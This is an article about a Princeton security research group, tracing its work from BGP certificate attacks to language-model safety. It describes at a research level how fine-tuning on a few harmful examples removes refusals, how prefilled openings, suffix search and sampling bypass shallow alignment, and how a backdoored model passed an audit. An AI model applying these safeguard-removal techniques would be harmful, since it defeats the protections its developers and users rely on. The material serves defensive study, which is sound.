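# Prateek Mittal's AI security and privacy research group at Princeton

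## The group and its move from network privacy to language models

Prateek Mittal leads a research group on computer security and privacy at Princeton University, where he is a professor of electrical and computer engineering. In its early years, the group studied how people browse the internet anonymously, how data is routed between networks, and how browsers distinguish genuine websites from fake ones. It began studying attacks on machine learning in about 2018, and since 2023 it has become best known for showing how easily the training that makes a chatbot decline dangerous requests can be undone.

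Mittal earned a master's degree in 2010 and a doctorate in 2012 at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, according to the university's *Prateek Mittal* (2024). The Blavatnik Awards' profile *Prateek Mittal* lists Nikita Borisov as his doctoral adviser and Dawn Song as his postdoctoral adviser at Berkeley. He came to Princeton in 2013, as Princeton Engineering's *Jamieson, Mittal named IEEE Fellows* (2026) notes, and was interim director of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy from 2022 to 2023.

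The group is one professor's lab, not an institute. Mittal's own page advertises places for students and postdoctoral fellows in "my group". He co-led the projects behind its best-known papers on language models with other professors, so others share the credit.

### A certificate for someone else's website

The group's network research on website certificates shows how it works. When a browser opens a secure connection to a bank, it needs evidence that the machine at the other end belongs to the bank. That evidence is a certificate, a digital file signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. To get one, the site's owner applies to the authority, which replies with a random value. The owner places the value on the site, and the authority fetches it to check that it is there. Anyone who can place the value there presumably controls the site.

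The check is vulnerable when the authority fetches the value. Its request crosses many separately run networks, which exchange routing information through the Border Gateway Protocol, a mostly insecure system. An attacker who announces a false route can divert the request to their own machine and answer it with the expected value. The authority then issues a real certificate to the attacker.

Henry Birge-Lee discovered this in 2017 as an undergraduate working with Mittal and Jennifer Rexford, a Princeton computer scientist. Lyon (2024), in *Internet researchers reach beyond academia to close major security loophole*, reports that the scheme took less than a minute on a laptop and could target any website. Visitors had no way to notice, because the certificate was genuine. Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues (2018) published the full study as *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP*.

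The remedy is to check from several places at once. A false route often takes hold in only part of the internet, so a second or third machine elsewhere will reach the real site, find no value there and return a failure. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, is the world's largest certificate authority. Its head, Josh Aas, happened to see Birge-Lee's 2017 talk and started working with the Princeton team soon afterwards. Let's Encrypt switched on the new check in February 2020. Aas, McCarney and Shoemaker (2020) explained in *Multi-Perspective Validation Improves Domain Validation Security* that an attacker now had to compromise three network paths at the same time.

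Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues describe the first rule in *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt*. The check from the authority's own data centre had to succeed, along with at least two of three remote checks, run from Oregon, Ohio and Frankfurt. Requiring all three would have been safer against attackers but would have turned away more honest applicants, whose checks sometimes fail because of slow updates or configuration mistakes. Under the two-of-three rule, about 1% of legitimate requests failed, and a second try usually fixed them. Let's Encrypt later raised the number of checks to five, one from the main data centre and four from remote locations, as McClure (2024) announced in *Let's Encrypt Continues Partnership with Princeton to Bolster Internet Security*.

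Checking control of a domain from several points on the internet gives a good deal of protection. *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* gives a resilience score for how hard it is to divert traffic and obtain a false certificate. The median score was 88% under the Let's Encrypt system and 76% with a single checking point. An attacker can still succeed with a false route that spreads widely enough, but such a route is much easier for others to see.

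Persuading the rest of the industry to follow took years, and Mittal described the effort to Lyon as "missionary work". Twenty-two certificate issuers voted for a requirement to check from several places, and none opposed it (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC067v3*, 2024). The requirement has applied to every publicly trusted authority since 15 March 2025, according to Google's *New security requirements adopted by HTTPS certificate industry*. Google's post also mentions real attacks of this kind, including one that caused direct losses of about $2 million. The Blavatnik citation credits Mittal's work with more than 2.5 billion certificates and over 350 million websites. ACM (2024), the computing society that gave him its Grace Murray Hopper Award, published the same figures in June 2024, before the rule applied to the other authorities, so the current totals are presumably higher.

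The group had come to routing partly through Tor, the anonymous browsing tool, which hides a user by passing traffic through a chain of relays. People who analysed Tor's anonymity had treated internet routing as outside their scope. *RAPTOR* (2015) showed that an organisation running part of the internet's infrastructure could exploit changes and asymmetries in routing to link users with their traffic. On the live Tor network, the matching was 95% accurate, with no false positives observed. *Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* (Sun, Apostolaki and colleagues, 2020) considered Tor, certificate authorities and bitcoin together, as applications that the same adversary could attack through this neglected routing layer.

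### From road signs to chatbots

Mittal made a similar complaint to Nathans in *How artificial intelligence can be turned against us*, saying that machine learning developers had worked as though no adversary were present. In its early studies, the group instead considered specific attackers.

In one attack, presented in May 2018, the attacker could alter a road sign but could not tamper with the car. Princeton Engineering's *Protecting smart machines from smart attacks* describes how slight changes to a restaurant sign made a recognition system classify it as a stop sign. Mittal found this kind of attack more surprising than data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training examples, because the system had learned from uncorrupted data and classified ordinary signs well.

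In 2019, Arjun Bhagoji, then a doctoral student, worked with two researchers at IBM on an attack related to data poisoning. Some companies keep users' data private by having each phone train a small model on its owner's data and send in only the model. Bhagoji showed that a single participant could send in a corrupted model that caused the shared model to make a chosen error. The test was modest (telling sandals from sneakers), but it showed that the privacy measure had created an opportunity for attack. Liwei Song, another student, found that defences against altered inputs weakened privacy, because they made it easier to work out whether a given person's record had been in the training data.

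All of this work was on image classifiers, mostly in the laboratory. Mittal told Nathans that he knew of no real accident caused by such an attack, although researchers at the security company McAfee had made a real car's autopilot misread a 35 mph sign as 85 mph.

From 2022 the group also worked on backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and that appear only when a chosen trigger is present. Many defences looked for poisoned training examples by assuming that the model's internal representations separate them from clean ones. Xiangyu Qi, Tinghao Xie and colleagues showed at a 2023 conference that an attacker who knows about this assumption can make it false. Chatbot defences that looked excellent also failed repeatedly once someone designed an attack specifically against them.

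A language model reads and produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Developers first train it on a vast amount of text, which produces a base model with no safety training. Safety alignment is further training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and a reply that declines is called a refusal. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, which customers often do to adapt a model to their own business. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone can run the model and retrain it. A jailbreak is any input or change that makes an aligned model answer requests it was trained to refuse.

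The group moved to language models in 2023, when Qi, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues reported in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that an altered image can jailbreak a model that accepts both images and text.

As in the network research, the students state who the attacker is, what he can do and what he wants before judging whether a system is secure. Security researchers call this a threat model. The certificate thief controls a network and wants a signature. The vandal can alter a sign, and the dishonest participant controls one phone among thousands. For chatbots, the attackers include a stranger who can only type, a customer with permission to fine-tune the model, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. A safeguard that stops the stranger may not stop the other two, so a claim that a model is "safe" means little until someone states which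 attackers it covers.

### Two words for two kinds of failure

The group argued for this way of thinking in a position paper, *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from a distinction that older industries make between safety, which means preventing harm that a system might do to the world around it, and security, which means protecting the system from malicious outsiders. In aviation, maintenance standards belong to safety and passenger screening to security, and different people do the two jobs.

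The mathematics differs as well. Accidents are fairly regular, so an engineer can collect examples, estimate how common each failure is and bring the average down. An attacker does not pick inputs at random. A fault that ordinary use triggers once in a million times is one that he may be able to trigger every time. Write $L(\theta, x)$ for the loss when a model with parameters $\theta$ receives input $x$. Safety work typically seeks the smallest average loss over some fixed range of inputs $D$,

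$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(\theta, x)],$$

while security work seeks the smallest worst case over everything in the attacker's power, $A$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x \in A} \; L(\theta, x).$$

Developers usually align a model for safety by gathering requests it ought to decline and training it to decline them. This reduces harm among people who are not trying to get around the training, but it guarantees little about resistance to attackers. Qi and colleagues think that much confusion comes from judging one by the standard of the other. Jailbreaks do not prove that alignment is worthless, and good behaviour with ordinary users is not evidence that a model can resist an attack. The two are therefore measured separately. The harmfulness rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully when nobody is attacking it, and the attack success rate is the same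 share under attack.

The distinction also helps answer a common objection to jailbreak research, which is that a jailbroken chatbot's instructions for building a bomb are usually naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues, writing in 2024, grant that the harm from current models is moderate. But they argue that a guardrail is supposed to hold, so its failure is a security failure however useful the chatbot's answer is, and that it is better to learn how guardrails break while models are weak. This is a reasonable case for doing the research, but it does not show that any particular jailbreak is dangerous, which matters when reading the group's later attack papers.

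Their practical worry is that people will use one term to cover both safety and security. Legislators might write rules for "AI safety" with accidents in mind, while the academics advising them assume that attacks are included. They cite some real precedents. A safe-learning programme at the US National Science Foundation expressly excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. The Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance in 2014 so that makers of medical devices would consider cybersecurity, although a framework for managing safety risks already existed. Their word count is less convincing. They found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times in the technical report for Meta's Llama 2 model, but a developer can test for attacks without using the word "security".

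The two aims can also conflict. Training an image classifier to withstand the worst attacks often makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures, which may leave it less safe for the people who use it. The authors admit that the boundary is blurry, because users sometimes provoke a chatbot out of curiosity, with no wish to harm anyone. The group's 2023 study of fine-tuning, which found that customers can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, does not fit clearly into either category. *AI Safety vs. AI Security (2025)*, a later paper by other researchers, also treats the two as distinct disciplines and calls for a single framework to manage both.

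### Collaborators and former students

The position paper's list of 25 authors is a fair guide to the people around the lab. Peter Henderson, a Princeton professor who has also written on legal liability for AI, co-advised Qi's doctorate with Mittal and is the last author of the fine-tuning study. Mengdi Wang, founding co-director of Princeton AI for Accelerated Invention, co-authored the image-jailbreak paper, which OpenAI cited in its safety documentation for GPT-4V. Danqi Chen is an expert in building language models. The students on Chen's group page have written theses on data selection and on training open models. The page doesn't list any of them as Mittal's student, but Chen co-advises one with Henderson.

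Ruoxi Jia of Virginia Tech worked on the fine-tuning study and also works with the group on separate research into how much each training example contributes to a finished model. Princeton University lists two 2025 papers on that question by Jia, Mittal, his former postdoctoral adviser Dawn Song, and others.

Several of the younger researchers have gone to companies that build AI. According to an undated mentor profile from MATS, a research training programme, Qi works at OpenAI on making language models robust. In an undated description of himself, David Huang says he is a researcher at Anthropic on leave from his doctorate under Mittal. Chong Xiang, who has published with Mittal, finished a Princeton doctorate in 2024 and joined NVIDIA's security and privacy research team in 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Chong Xiang*. OpenAI, Google and Intel have also given Mittal faculty research awards.

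## How fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals

In August 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Meta had already published the parameters of its Llama 2 models, with a guide that recommended fine-tuning them. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that safety alignment adjusted. That October, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning often removed a model's refusals, even when the customer did not intend it to.

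### What fine-tuning optimises

Each training example has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions to the model), a user's message $u_i$, and the reply $a_i$ that the customer wants. Write $\theta$ for the aligned model's parameters and $\Delta\theta$ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them. With $m$ examples, training seeks

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta),$$

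where $p$ is the probability that the changed model gives to the wanted reply. In words, training adjusts the parameters until the replies in the dataset are as likely as possible. A reply with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a reply with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the replies that the model was least inclined to give count most. Nothing in the formula rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests that are absent from the dataset.

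To test whether models still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues collected 330 such requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. The test set is now known as HEx-PHI, short for Human-Extended Policy-Oriented Harmful Instruction Benchmark. GPT-4 was given the policy, the request, the model's answer and a scoring guide, and scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. The study uses this term even where the fine-tuning was itself an attack, so some of its harmfulness rates are, strictly speaking, attack success rates.

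The team checked the judge against human raters, but the score measures whether an answer breaks the policy. The team admits that this leaves out how practical the answer is and how much damage it could do.

### Three levels of risk

At the first level, a customer trains the model on openly harmful requests and answers. At the third, a customer with no bad intentions trains it on an ordinary dataset. The table gives the harmfulness rate before and after fine-tuning for both levels.

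| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the team kept the same before and after training.

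Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20. Developers had used thousands or millions of examples to train it to refuse such requests. None of the ten examples appeared in the test, so the model had become willing to answer harmful requests in general rather than just memorising answers to the test requests. In a later policy brief, the researchers interpret this as the removal of a guardrail, which exposed behaviour the model was already capable of. That seems right, since ten examples are far too few to teach a model to write malware and hate speech. The fine-tuned models also remained competent at ordinary tasks.

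At the second level, fine-tuning on ten examples with no openly harmful content raised the rate to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data has a smaller but perhaps more troubling effect. Before training on Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to about 18 of the 330 requests. After one pass through the data, it did so for about 105. Llama-2-7b-Chat went from one request to about 53. A company that fine-tuned a tutoring app this way might never notice the change, because the app would still teach well.

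Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training it to be more helpful may work against its training to refuse. They did not determine which explanation was correct, and the group later proposed an explanation based on the first few tokens of a reply. The damage also varied by topic. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected, possibly because of gaps in the developers' safety data or something in the text on which the models were first trained.

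### Mixing, screening and auditing

The simplest remedy is to add examples of refusals to the customer's data. When the team mixed 100 of them with the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. The model still gave about 76 harmful answers out of 330, compared with six before any fine-tuning.

Mixing refusal examples into ordinary data helped less. Adding 500 to Alpaca cut the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, but with 1,000 it was 22.1%, so adding more did not keep helping. The researchers had expected an incomplete recovery, because developers build the original refusals partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers guide its training, while the remedy only shows the model some refusals to copy. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can add refusal examples to every customer's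 data, but nobody can force a person who has downloaded an open-weight model to use them.

A provider can also screen the data before training, but the screening of the time was weak. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17 of the 100 harmful requests and 21 of the 100 harmful answers, and the check built into the fine-tuning service flagged none of the examples. A better filter was possible, since GPT-4, used as a judge, gave all 100 examples the top score for harm. But even a perfect filter for harmful content would pass Alpaca, which contains none. Screening also requires the provider to inspect its customers' data, which may be private. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that filters which judge each training example as a whole can miss harmful content inside it, and proposed a defence that works during training.

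The third remedy is to audit the finished model by running a test such as HEx-PHI before anyone uses it. This should catch the problem in the tutoring company's model. It is less reliable against an attacker, who may have given the model a backdoor that the test's requests do not trigger. Qi and colleagues demonstrated this with a backdoored model that scored 4.2% on the ordinary test, close to the original model's 1.8%, but 63.3% when the trigger was present.

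### OpenAI, the press and a policy brief

The team told OpenAI about the results before publishing them, and warned readers that OpenAI might add protections that would make the experiments hard to repeat. They withheld their test requests and the models' answers at first, partly because some answers contained what looked like real links to malicious websites. The New York Times covered the study that month in *Researchers Say Guardrails Built Around A.I. Systems Are Not So Sturdy* (2023).

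Two months later, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) reported the same weakness in GPT-4, a stronger model, in *We Found Exploits in GPT-4's Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs*. Fine-tuning on either 15 harmful examples or 100 benign ones could remove its core safeguards. The October study had treated GPT-4 as a model that outsiders perhaps could not modify.

Legislators were debating whether to restrict the release of open models when Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) wrote a Stanford brief for policymakers, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*. They argued that the distinction between open and closed models was less useful than it looked, because a closed model that customers can fine-tune carries much the same risk as an open one. They wanted providers to warn customers that refusals may not survive fine-tuning, and to share their safety data so that customers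 could restore those refusals. They also asked governments for guidelines and legal protection for researchers who test models responsibly.

The comparison between open and closed models fits the 2023 experiments but is a little too strong as a general rule. The provider of a closed model can mix safety examples into a customer's training data, screen that data, audit the fine-tuned model, and withdraw it if it is unsafe. The brief acknowledges that closed models may become better suited to such protections. The October study also raised a legal problem that these measures don't address. If a customer accidentally removes a model's refusals and someone is hurt, the fine-tuning may break the causal link to the original developer, and it was unclear whether anyone would be liable.

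### Re-testing defences for open models

Any protection for an open-weight model has to be in its parameters before release. Several teams have tried to train models whose safeguards resist later fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested two of these defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025, first appeared in December 2024).

One was RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful questions and answers into something close to random noise. Domenic Rosati and colleagues reported that the protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The other was TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues released in August 2024. TAR first suppresses a model's knowledge of subjects such as biological weapons, then trains the model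 against simulated attacks so that the knowledge is hard to restore. Hazardous knowledge is measured here with a four-option multiple-choice test, on which guessing scores 25%.

Qi and colleagues first reran the attacks from the original RepNoise and TAR evaluations. RepNoise's test code had always presented the training data in the same order. When they shuffled the order and ran each attack five times, some runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. For TAR, they ran three of the original attacks five times each, including two that had failed completely in the published results. In the best run of each, the model scored more than 60% on questions about biological hazards, close to its score before the defence was applied. The published figures were within the range of the new results, so the original authors had reported honestly, but an attacker can repeat an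 attack and keep the best result.

A standard training program also produced more consistent attacks than the custom programs used in the original tests, and slight changes to the training settings made an unreliable attack on TAR reliable. The first version of TAR scored near 25% on questions about hazardous topics, so it seemed to have lost that knowledge. It scored above 45% when the team put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers.

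Fine-tuning on data with no harmful content brought back harmful abilities in both cases, although both defences had supposedly removed the underlying knowledge from the model. The data did not contain that knowledge, so it must still have been in the model. TAR's protection seems to have depended at least partly on making the first steps (parameter updates) of any further training unstable, which might slow an attacker down.

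The paper also objects that the TAR team averaged its results over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on one method with one dataset. Two attacks of another kind had already largely broken the defence in the original tests, but the average hid this worst case.

Because of these failures, Qi and colleagues ask researchers to state which changes to a model their defence is meant to withstand, design attacks specifically against it, repeat the attacks with different random choices, and look for side effects. They compare this with the rating of burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 safe has withstood an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, and its maker claims only that. A defence that only stopped fine-tuning on Alpaca from weakening refusals would be useful, as long as nobody advertised it as protection against attackers.

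The exchange between the Princeton team and the developers of the two defences appears to have been friendly. The team consulted both groups to confirm that it had reproduced their methods correctly, and thanked Rosati and Tamirisa for comments. In October 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues found that some of their training data was contaminated and released a second version of the model. At their request, Qi's team used this version for most of its tests. It no longer failed when the question format changed, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the TAR paper, thanks Qi, Wei, Mittal and others for discussions. Tamirisa and colleagues had originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the abstract of the paper's conference version claims "hundreds of steps".

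Companies had not widely adopted such defences by late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemma models and xAI's Grok 1 as released without tamper-resistant safeguards. OpenAI and Google were both selling fine-tuning of closed models, and Google had safety measures in place for it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports no sign in public disclosures that developers thoroughly tested how dangerous their open models become once someone removes the safeguards.

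### Longer attacks and harmless data

Newer defences have not escaped the problem. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen and asked what happens if the attacker simply continues training. Some of the fifteen try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and others try to make it useless if it does. Many of them simulate an attack during the defender's own training, with an objective of the form

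$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'),$$

where $\theta'$ is the model after a short simulated attack. The first term keeps the released model safe and useful. The second, with weight $\lambda$, penalises a bad outcome at $\theta'$, such as a model that has begun to comply. The weakness is that $\theta'$ is only a few steps away. The defender has to choose the length of the simulation before release, and the attacker chooses the length of the real attack afterwards.

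The team tested six of the defences on Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β, using three training settings for each combination of defence and model, for 72 runs in total. The model became more harmful in every run, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the harshest setting, the six protected versions of Llama-3.1 scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected model scored 0.528.

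One exception was a defence called VAA, which kept Zephyr's score below 0.07 throughout, although the protected model was considerably less capable than the original even before the attack. In some other runs, the model became harmful only as it lost general ability, a partial success for the defender. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, with one harmful dataset, and did not re-test RepNoise or TAR. Their result still makes it hard to call any of the six defences durable.

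The finding about harmless data has needed more revision. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage to refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but that certain harmless data weakened them substantially in all three models. They also note that moderation tools flag examples in some of the supposedly benign datasets used in earlier research.

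Their explanation is that aligned models sometimes refuse harmless questions, and training them to answer those questions can teach them to refuse less in general, including when requests are harmful. This does not always happen. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B refused 91% of the questions in one harmless dataset and 94% in another before training. The attack success rate was 69% after training on the first dataset and 5% after training on the second. The second dataset had a superficial pattern that let the model fit the answers without changing how it treated other requests.

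A modest amount of deliberately harmful training still removes most refusals from the small open-weight models in these tests, as it did in 2023, and the defences tested since then mostly delay the loss. The claim about ordinary data holds in a weaker form because the damage depends heavily on the model and the dataset. Alpaca's effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo is therefore a poor guide to what a customer should expect today. Neither 2026 study tested a commercial fine-tuning service, where the provider can combine screening, mixing and auditing.

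## Why refusals are fragile: safety training that reaches only the first words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed a reason why refusals are so easy to remove, a question the 2023 fine-tuning study had left open. They argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's reply and leaves the rest much as it was in the base model, which they called shallow safety alignment. Mittal and Henderson led the work jointly, and it won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, according to Princeton Engineering's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*.

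### What a refusal opening does

Aligned models refuse with stock phrases. On HEx-PHI, the group's test set, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

To test whether these openings were only a matter of style, Qi and colleagues fixed the first words of each reply from the base models. Without a fixed opening, the Llama-2 base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. The rate fell to 2.1% when replies began with "I apologize, but I cannot", and to between 5.4% and 16.4% with other refusal openings. The Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4% to as little as 1.0%. Ordinary text contains plenty of refusals, so a base model has already learned how they continue. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by training it only to begin with a refusal.

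Whether developers' training really works this way is a separate matter, and the team checked it by comparing the aligned and base models at each position in a reply. Their measure was KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where $P(v)$ and $Q(v)$ are the probabilities that the aligned and base models give to $v$ as the next token. It is zero when the two models agree. If the aligned model gives 0.99 to a refusal word and 0.01 to everything else, while the base model gives 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 2.2.

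The team measured the divergence between the aligned and base models token by token, using harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written to the HEx-PHI requests. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. So after the first few words of a harmful answer, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the first token of a harmful answer has probability 0.001 and the rest follows with probability 0.9. The whole answer then has probability 0.0009, or about one in 1,100, and the model passes its safety tests. If something raises the first token's probability to 0.5, the whole answer's probability rises to 0.45, although nothing else about the model has changed.

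### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute this to two stages of training. In one, the model learns to copy replies written by people, and nobody naturally writes a reply that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In the other, the model is rewarded or penalised for its own replies. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it is hardly ever penalised for what it would have written after a harmful opening.

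Later researchers have tried to make this precise. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considered training that reduces expected harm while penalising departures from the base model. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. Young proved that the training signal for reducing harm at position $t$ is the average, over possible beginnings of the reply, of

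$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big),$$

the covariance between that expected harm and the direction in which the parameters must move to make token $y_t$ likelier. If the opening has already settled whether the reply is harmful, the choice of a later token makes no difference to $h_t$, and the covariance is zero. Shallow alignment is then the best solution to the problem that developers set, and more data or longer training won't deepen it. The signal vanishes completely only if the opening settles the matter completely. In a real reply it may just be weak.

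Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. Training on a token that the model already predicts confidently changes the model little, and a base model predicts the later words of a refusal quite well once the refusal has begun. In their measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions. Their proof assumes that this probability is close to 1, but the measured values were not, so they treat the measurement as support for a looser version of the argument.

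The training data may also contribute. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (a separate team that included Mengdi Wang) found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the difference between preferred and rejected replies often lies in the early tokens.

### One weakness behind several attacks

The idea connects jailbreaks that had looked unrelated. Users of some services, and anyone running an open-weight model, can write the start of the model's reply themselves and so bypass the opening refusal. Other attackers use a computer search to find text that makes an agreeable opening more likely when added to a request. Others sample many replies under varied settings until one does not start with a refusal. In each case the attacker only has to get past the opening, because the model is likely to comply after that.

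Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changes the model most at the first tokens, because the aligned model gave those tokens the lowest probability. With the invented numbers above, the first token adds 6.9 to the sum that training reduces, far more than any later token. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 study, the first tokens produced by far the largest updates. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

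The researchers also suggested why training on harmless data can weaken refusals. An aligned model assigns a very high probability to starting its reply to an ordinary request with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Many datasets go straight to the answer, so the first training steps sharply change how the model opens its replies, and it may lose its refusal openings along with the pleasantries.

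The timing fits this explanation, which Qi and colleagues offer only as a hypothesis. On Samsum, a set of dialogues to summarise, the attack success rate was 22.1% after ten training steps and 25.5% after more than 600. In another comparison, starting with smaller steps and increasing them gradually reduced the final rate from 23.4% to 3.8%, and the summaries were just as good. This suggests that starting with smaller steps is a useful precaution with very little downside for honest customers.

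### Training a model to recover

If a model never learns what to do after a bad start, one remedy is to train it on examples of recovery. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They cut the harmful answer off after $k$ tokens and trained the model to continue with the refusal. Such examples do not turn up in ordinary training data because replies that switch to a refusal mid-sentence read oddly.

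The full objective was

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $x'$ and $y'$ are harmless requests and the original model's own answers to them. The second term keeps the model useful. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2.

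After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat differed from its base model much further into harmful answers. The table gives its attack success rates on HEx-PHI.

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Search for text to add to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

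The method made the model slightly less useful. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, later retested the method on the same Llama model. In those tests, it cut the success rate of supplied openings from 23.0% to 0.8% and that of the search attack from 51.0% to 1.6%.

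These results are better evidence for the theory than the KL measurements, because the team changed the supposed cause and the attacks became weaker. They also suggest that shallow safety training is not the only cause. The search attack still worked on nearly a fifth of requests in the Princeton test, and harmful fine-tuning raised the recovery-trained model's attack success rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original. Mittal told Princeton Engineering that deeper alignment is necessary for robust defences but not sufficient.

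The protection also weakens as the harmful text gets longer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, gave a recovery-trained version of Gemma-2-9B the first 500 tokens of harmful answers. It refused to continue between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the test set. The ordinary version almost never refused, so the training helped, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that it "merely pushes the failure point deeper". Lyu and colleagues similarly argue that depth is only part of the problem, because a model tends to continue whatever it has begun at any point in a reply. They train the model to return to a refusal from the harmful passages it is most likely to continue.

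Other teams have adapted recovery training to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), the model starts from unsafe reasoning written by another model and is rewarded for correcting it. It is also trained to recover from excessive caution about harmless requests. Rewards may work better here than fixed examples because, according to *Self-ReSET* (2026), prepared examples of recovery differ too much from the mistakes a model makes by itself.

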